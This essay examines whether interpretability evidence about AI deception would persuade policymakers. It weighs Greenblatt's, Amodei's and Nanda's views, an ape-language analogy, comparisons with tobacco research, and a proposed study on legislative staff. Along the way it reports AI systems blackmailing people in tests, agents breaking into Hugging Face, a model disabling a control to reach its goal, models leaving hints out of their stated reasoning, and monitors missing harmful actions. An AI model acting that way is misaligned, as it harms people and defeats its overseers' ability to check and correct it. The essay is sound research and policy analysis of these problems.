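Greenblatt offers almost no evidence for his main claim, as the commenter Aaron Scher pointed out. Scher suggested testing it against past cases such as CFCs, climate change and tobacco. The CFC case partly contradicts Greenblatt, because the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans before anyone had measured any damage to the ozone layer. But any competent chemist could repeat the laboratory work on chlorine, whereas outsiders usually can't examine the activations of an AI company's best model. People could also manage without those spray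 cans, while withdrawing the model would cost a great deal. Tobacco fits Greenblatt's view better, since companies kept denying the danger for decades after scientists had found several of the steps from smoke to cancer.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought Greenblatt was criticising a plan few people had. He expected that if a deception probe gave a worrying result, researchers would investigate until they had either produced behaviour that anyone could understand or found that the result was a false alarm. Greenblatt replied that he often heard people discuss internal tests without any such follow-up.

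Another commenter, Francesca Gomez, compared internal evidence to an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Doctors sometimes treat a patient who has no outward symptoms because they have learned which EEG patterns come before trouble. Policymakers might similarly come to trust a probe that had often predicted visible misbehaviour. But human brains work in much the same way from one generation to the next, while a new AI model may represent deception differently from the models on which researchers tested the probe. Gomez also thought that internal evidence would persuade only officials who wanted to detect misbehaviour, because others could easily dismiss a signal they couldn't interpret.

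A reader of the version on Redwood Research's blog took the post as a challenge to interpretability researchers to explain their work better. That may help, but a legislator who hears a clearer explanation of a probe still has to trust the people who built it.

### Amodei's search for a smoking gun

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took nearly the opposite view in the same month, April 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he blames the polarised debate about AI risk partly on the fact that nobody can see inside the models. Experiments had shown models lying under somewhat artificial conditions, but he knew of no solid evidence that they sought power or deceived people in real use. That left theoretical arguments, and Amodei sympathised both with people who found them compelling and with those who found them laughable.

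He also thought behaviour was an unreliable guide to deception, because a deceptive model would try to behave well. He thought testing for deception by talking to the model was a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Researchers who could read a model's thoughts might catch it "red-handed", and he considered interpretability the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence. He doubted that weaker evidence would make companies slow down.

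Amodei's prediction has not held up well so far. The most persuasive evidence of 2026 came from records of what agents did to Hugging Face, and nobody needed to read the agents' activations to know that a break-in had happened. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject, since his essay says Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain an advantage over competitors. But he was right that behaviour leaves room for argument about motives, because a model could take the same action whether it was working against its developers or had misunderstood its situation.

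Experiments on Claude suggest that role-playing does not fully explain why models blackmail people in tests, although people often dismiss bad results that way. Models learn from huge numbers of human stories, so a model that finds evidence of an affair in a fictional office may simply continue the plot. If this were the whole explanation, models should blackmail people more often when they think the scenario is fictional. The experiments found that they did so less often, judging by what Opus 4 wrote before acting and by the effects of editing Sonnet 4.5's activations.

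A sceptic can reply that Opus 4 was playing a character who believed the story. Internal evidence could test this in a way that behaviour can't, because researchers could check whether a model represents a story as fiction while writing that it is real. They would then need to change that representation and see whether the behaviour changed. A clear result would answer the sceptic well, but Anthropic's attempts to find such mismatches in real incidents produced only weak results.

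### Nanda's doubts and the narrower aims of 2026

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable protection against deceptive AI. He reasoned that a model can easily say what people want to hear, while faking its internal computations seems much harder. He now thinks he held behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. The tools for reading activations also make errors, and when researchers find no deception in a model, it is very hard to show that they haven't missed any.

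Nanda still wants to use internal methods alongside others, because the different methods may fail in different cases. Suppose one monitor reads a model's text, another reads its activations, and each misses 20% of harmful actions. Only 4% of harmful actions escape both monitors if their misses are independent, but 20% still escape if both miss the same cases.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues announced that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Google DeepMind's companion post describes the new aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". The researchers want enough evidence to decide whether a model meant to do a particular harmful thing or was just confused, and resampling is one of their tools. They expect this to matter most when a model misbehaves rarely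 and hides it well, since constant misbehaviour needs no special investigation.

Anthropic has made a similar change. In 2025 Amodei hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's team now focuses on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, including investigations of real incidents and "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment". Lindsey also gives a reason internal evidence may soon matter more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

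This makes Greenblatt's problem worse, because as written reasoning becomes less informative, the remaining evidence about motives will be the kind he expects to persuade the fewest people. Anthropic's own definition of misalignment raises a similar problem. According to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company defined it in August 2026 as a property of a computation, which "need not be observable". The definition refers to what a reasonable person would conclude with full understanding, perhaps using tools that do not exist yet. A regulator could hardly enforce this definition, though it may be sensible for researchers.

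### Audits that look inside

If auditors, insurers and buyers demanded internal evidence, it might matter even without persuading any politician. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) proposes that developers build models so that others can inspect them. An auditor could trace a decision to the parts of the model that produced it, and a certifier could repeat standard interventions on each new version to check that those parts still worked the same way. An insurer could set its prices partly by how robust those parts were.

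This would put Greenblatt's third exception into practice, because the parties would agree in advance what a given finding requires them to do. But the tools are not ready. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability takes a lot of expert work and does not yet scale to the largest models, and they warn of "explanation theater", convincing explanations that fail when tested. A company certified on the basis of such an explanation could be more dangerous than one with no certificate, because people would stop checking.

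A paid certificate also gives developers a reason to train models until the scan shows no problems. Amodei recommends that developers treat internal tests like a hidden exam, neither training models on them nor consulting them too often during development. In 2025 he also thought it was too early to require such scans by law, since nobody could say what the law should specify.

### The lesson of the signing chimpanzees

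*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), makes the most thorough case against the behavioural research. It compares studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims of its own, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers were impressed, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had also hoped to show that apes could use language. He recorded every interaction with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences", 16 signs long, was a repeated demand for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

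Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the danger of AI scheming seriously. Three of their objections matter most to a policymaker.

One objection is that the prompts are contrived. In one study, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered, then let it discover that its developers wanted something different. When the model disabled a control to reach its goal, the researchers called this scheming. A real incident answers this objection best, since nobody wrote the prompt to provoke the result. The incidents of 2026 answer it only partly, because they began in hacking tests. An internal finding from the same contrived scenario would not answer it at all, because the activations would also be a response to the prompt.

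Another objection is that researchers rely on striking anecdotes. Suppose a harmless model produces something that looks like blackmail in 1% of its runs, whatever the prompt. A researcher who tries 200 different prompts once each will see at least one case with a probability of:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Running the successful prompt again many times shows whether the result was luck. The harmless model would produce about one case in 100 runs, whereas Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. That rate is too high to be luck, even though, as David Sacks pointed out, the researchers rewrote the prompt more than 200 times. The scenario is still contrived. Resampling can also test for luck in real incidents. It showed that Anthropic's one reassuring anecdote, in which a model stopped when it recognised a real company, was mostly luck. Internal evidence can be anecdotal too, since a researcher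 can pick out a striking activation as easily as a striking sentence.

The third objection is that researchers write that a model "knows" or "schemes" because its chain of thought looks like a person's thinking. In one experiment, models given a hint to the answer often used it, but mentioned it in only 20–30% of cases. The omissions may only mean that the written reasoning is incomplete, though some researchers took them as a sign of concealment.

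Sceptics may object that researchers are attributing mental states to a model. At present, resampling usually answers this objection better than internal evidence does. If a model stops attacking once researchers tell it that access is prohibited, anyone can understand the result without deciding what the model believes. Internal evidence concerns what happens before the model writes anything, but researchers still have to name the patterns they find, and a label like "desperate" can raise the same objection. Internal evidence becomes more useful when two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation that researchers can construct.

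### How far the comparison with disease goes

The evidence about AI resembles the evidence in the older disputes in several ways:

| Evidence about AI | Nearest equivalent | Weakness they share |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of incidents in real use | Death rates among smokers | Other differences between the groups could explain the result |
| Staged tests | Tar painted on mice | The result may not carry over |
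| Findings about activations | Smoke chemicals binding to the p53 gene | They show a possible route to harm, but not how often it leads there |
| Resampling | None | – |

Greenblatt expects AI to follow the pattern of smoking, where counting deaths did more than molecular biology to convince people. But the smoking dispute was about whether cigarettes caused cancer at all, whereas nobody disputed that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The argument is about why they did it and whether other models would do the same. Knowing the mechanism helps more with those questions, as it did with saccharin.

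Researchers can resample a model's behaviour from the same point in the same record after changing one sentence. If the behaviour changes, a sceptic can't blame a hidden confounder, as Fisher did with smoking. Tobacco researchers had no equivalent, because they couldn't observe the same smoker's life again without cigarettes. But models increasingly detect when they are in a staged test, a problem that experiments on mice did not have.

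AI models also change within months. What Doll learned about cigarettes in 1954 was still true in 2004. By the time researchers have explained one model's behaviour, its maker may have replaced it and can say that the problem has gone. That is hard to check by counting. Anthropic initially found about one break-in per 47,000 test runs. If a new model had the same rate, the chance of seeing no break-ins in *n* runs would be:

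(1 − 1/47,000)ⁿ

This falls to 5% only when *n* reaches about 141,000, so outside testers would need about that many clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the new model was any better. An internal explanation that held for several generations of models would help here, but nobody has one yet.

Finally, an outside researcher can re-run a private AI model or read its activations only if the company allows it. Tobacco companies hid their own research, but they couldn't stop Doll from writing to doctors or Auerbach from examining lungs. The main evidence outsiders can get without an AI company's permission is of a model's behaviour in the outside world, since a victim such as Hugging Face can examine its own systems.

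### The argument over "evidence-based" AI policy

A separate dispute is over how much evidence governments should demand. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI models, saying that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such demands can prevent anyone from collecting the evidence.

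One comparison puts statements about AI beside older ones about tobacco and climate change, with the subjects removed, so that readers can guess which is which. In one, a cancer doctor tells Congress in 1965 to take no action "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". The resemblance is striking, but it does not show that the demand for evidence is wrong, since the same demand would have been good advice about the swine flu vaccine in 1976.

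Casper and colleagues' better argument is that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because the documents may appear in court. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Even if each flight had carried a 28% chance of disaster, there would have been a 5% chance of nine safe flights in a row.

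Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what companies may do from rules about how they do it. Uncertainty can be a reason to delay a ban on some use of AI, but it is also a reason to make companies register their largest models, record their safety tests and report incidents, since these rules produce evidence and cost fairly little. Bradford Hill would probably have agreed, since he thought that cheap precautions need less proof. By Casper and colleagues' count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of 15 such measures and the United States one.

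Newsom had meanwhile asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence includes more than harm that has already happened. They also count predictions, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. They recommend protecting whistleblowers and setting up a system for reporting harmful events. Rishi Bommasani had been the lead author of a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised as vague. Casper and colleagues also complained that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed industry ties. By June 2025 the two sides agreed on much, although the California group took no position on any particular bill.

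Reports of harmful events could become the basis of an AI epidemiology, but like METR's list of 44 cases, they couldn't be used to calculate rates unless companies also reported how much people use each system. Without usage figures, a rise in incidents might only mean that a model had become more popular.

Epidemiology also can't show the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Opponents of SB 1047 complained that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, but direct evidence would exist only after such casualties had occurred. For dangers like this, policymakers have to rely on staged tests, theory or mechanisms, as they did when they first restricted CFCs. This is a better reason to invest in internal evidence than the hope that it will be unusually persuasive.

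### An experiment on legislative staff

Researchers could test the disagreement between Greenblatt and Amodei on the people who advise legislators. They could start with a model in which they had planted a fault, such as a habit of faking the results of safety checks, so that they would know the truth and would not have to deceive anyone about it. They would then randomly assign one staff member from each office to one of three groups:

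| What staff read | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A record of the model faking results | How persuasive behaviour is by itself |
| A finding that the model's activations represent a result as false while it reports a pass | Greenblatt's claim that internal evidence won't persuade people by itself |
| Both | Whether internal evidence adds anything to behaviour |

The second group's text would have to describe the finding without mentioning any time the model was caught. Before the experiment, specialists would read either the record or the finding and estimate how likely the model was to fake results in future. The researchers would revise the texts until both led to about the same estimate.

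Staff would say how likely they thought the model was to fake results again, and whether they would advise their legislator to support a bill requiring independent tests. They would then read a sceptic's reply and answer again. The reply to the behavioural record might be that the testers had pushed the model into faking results, and the reply to the internal finding might be that the researchers had only guessed what the pattern meant. The second answer matters because policymakers rarely hear evidence without also hearing someone attack it. Internal evidence might persuade fewer people at first but remain more persuasive after the reply, or it might stop persuading them as soon as someone questioned the researchers' interpretation.

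The main difficulty is finding enough sceptics. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group who would recommend the bill. If the shares were 40% and 50%, each group would need 384 people, or 1,152 in all. The United States has about 7,300 state legislative offices. If a third of them had a suitable sceptic, there would be about 2,400 sceptics, and nearly half would have to take part. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 4,600 sceptics, which is more than the total available.

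Researchers could save places in the main study by testing some comparisons on the public first. One group could read the behavioural record with results from resampling, which may be easier to understand than activations and harder to dismiss than a single incident. Another version could show people a false alarm from a model with no fault, to test whether they are less persuaded when the internal evidence is wrong. Researchers would explain the truth to them afterwards.
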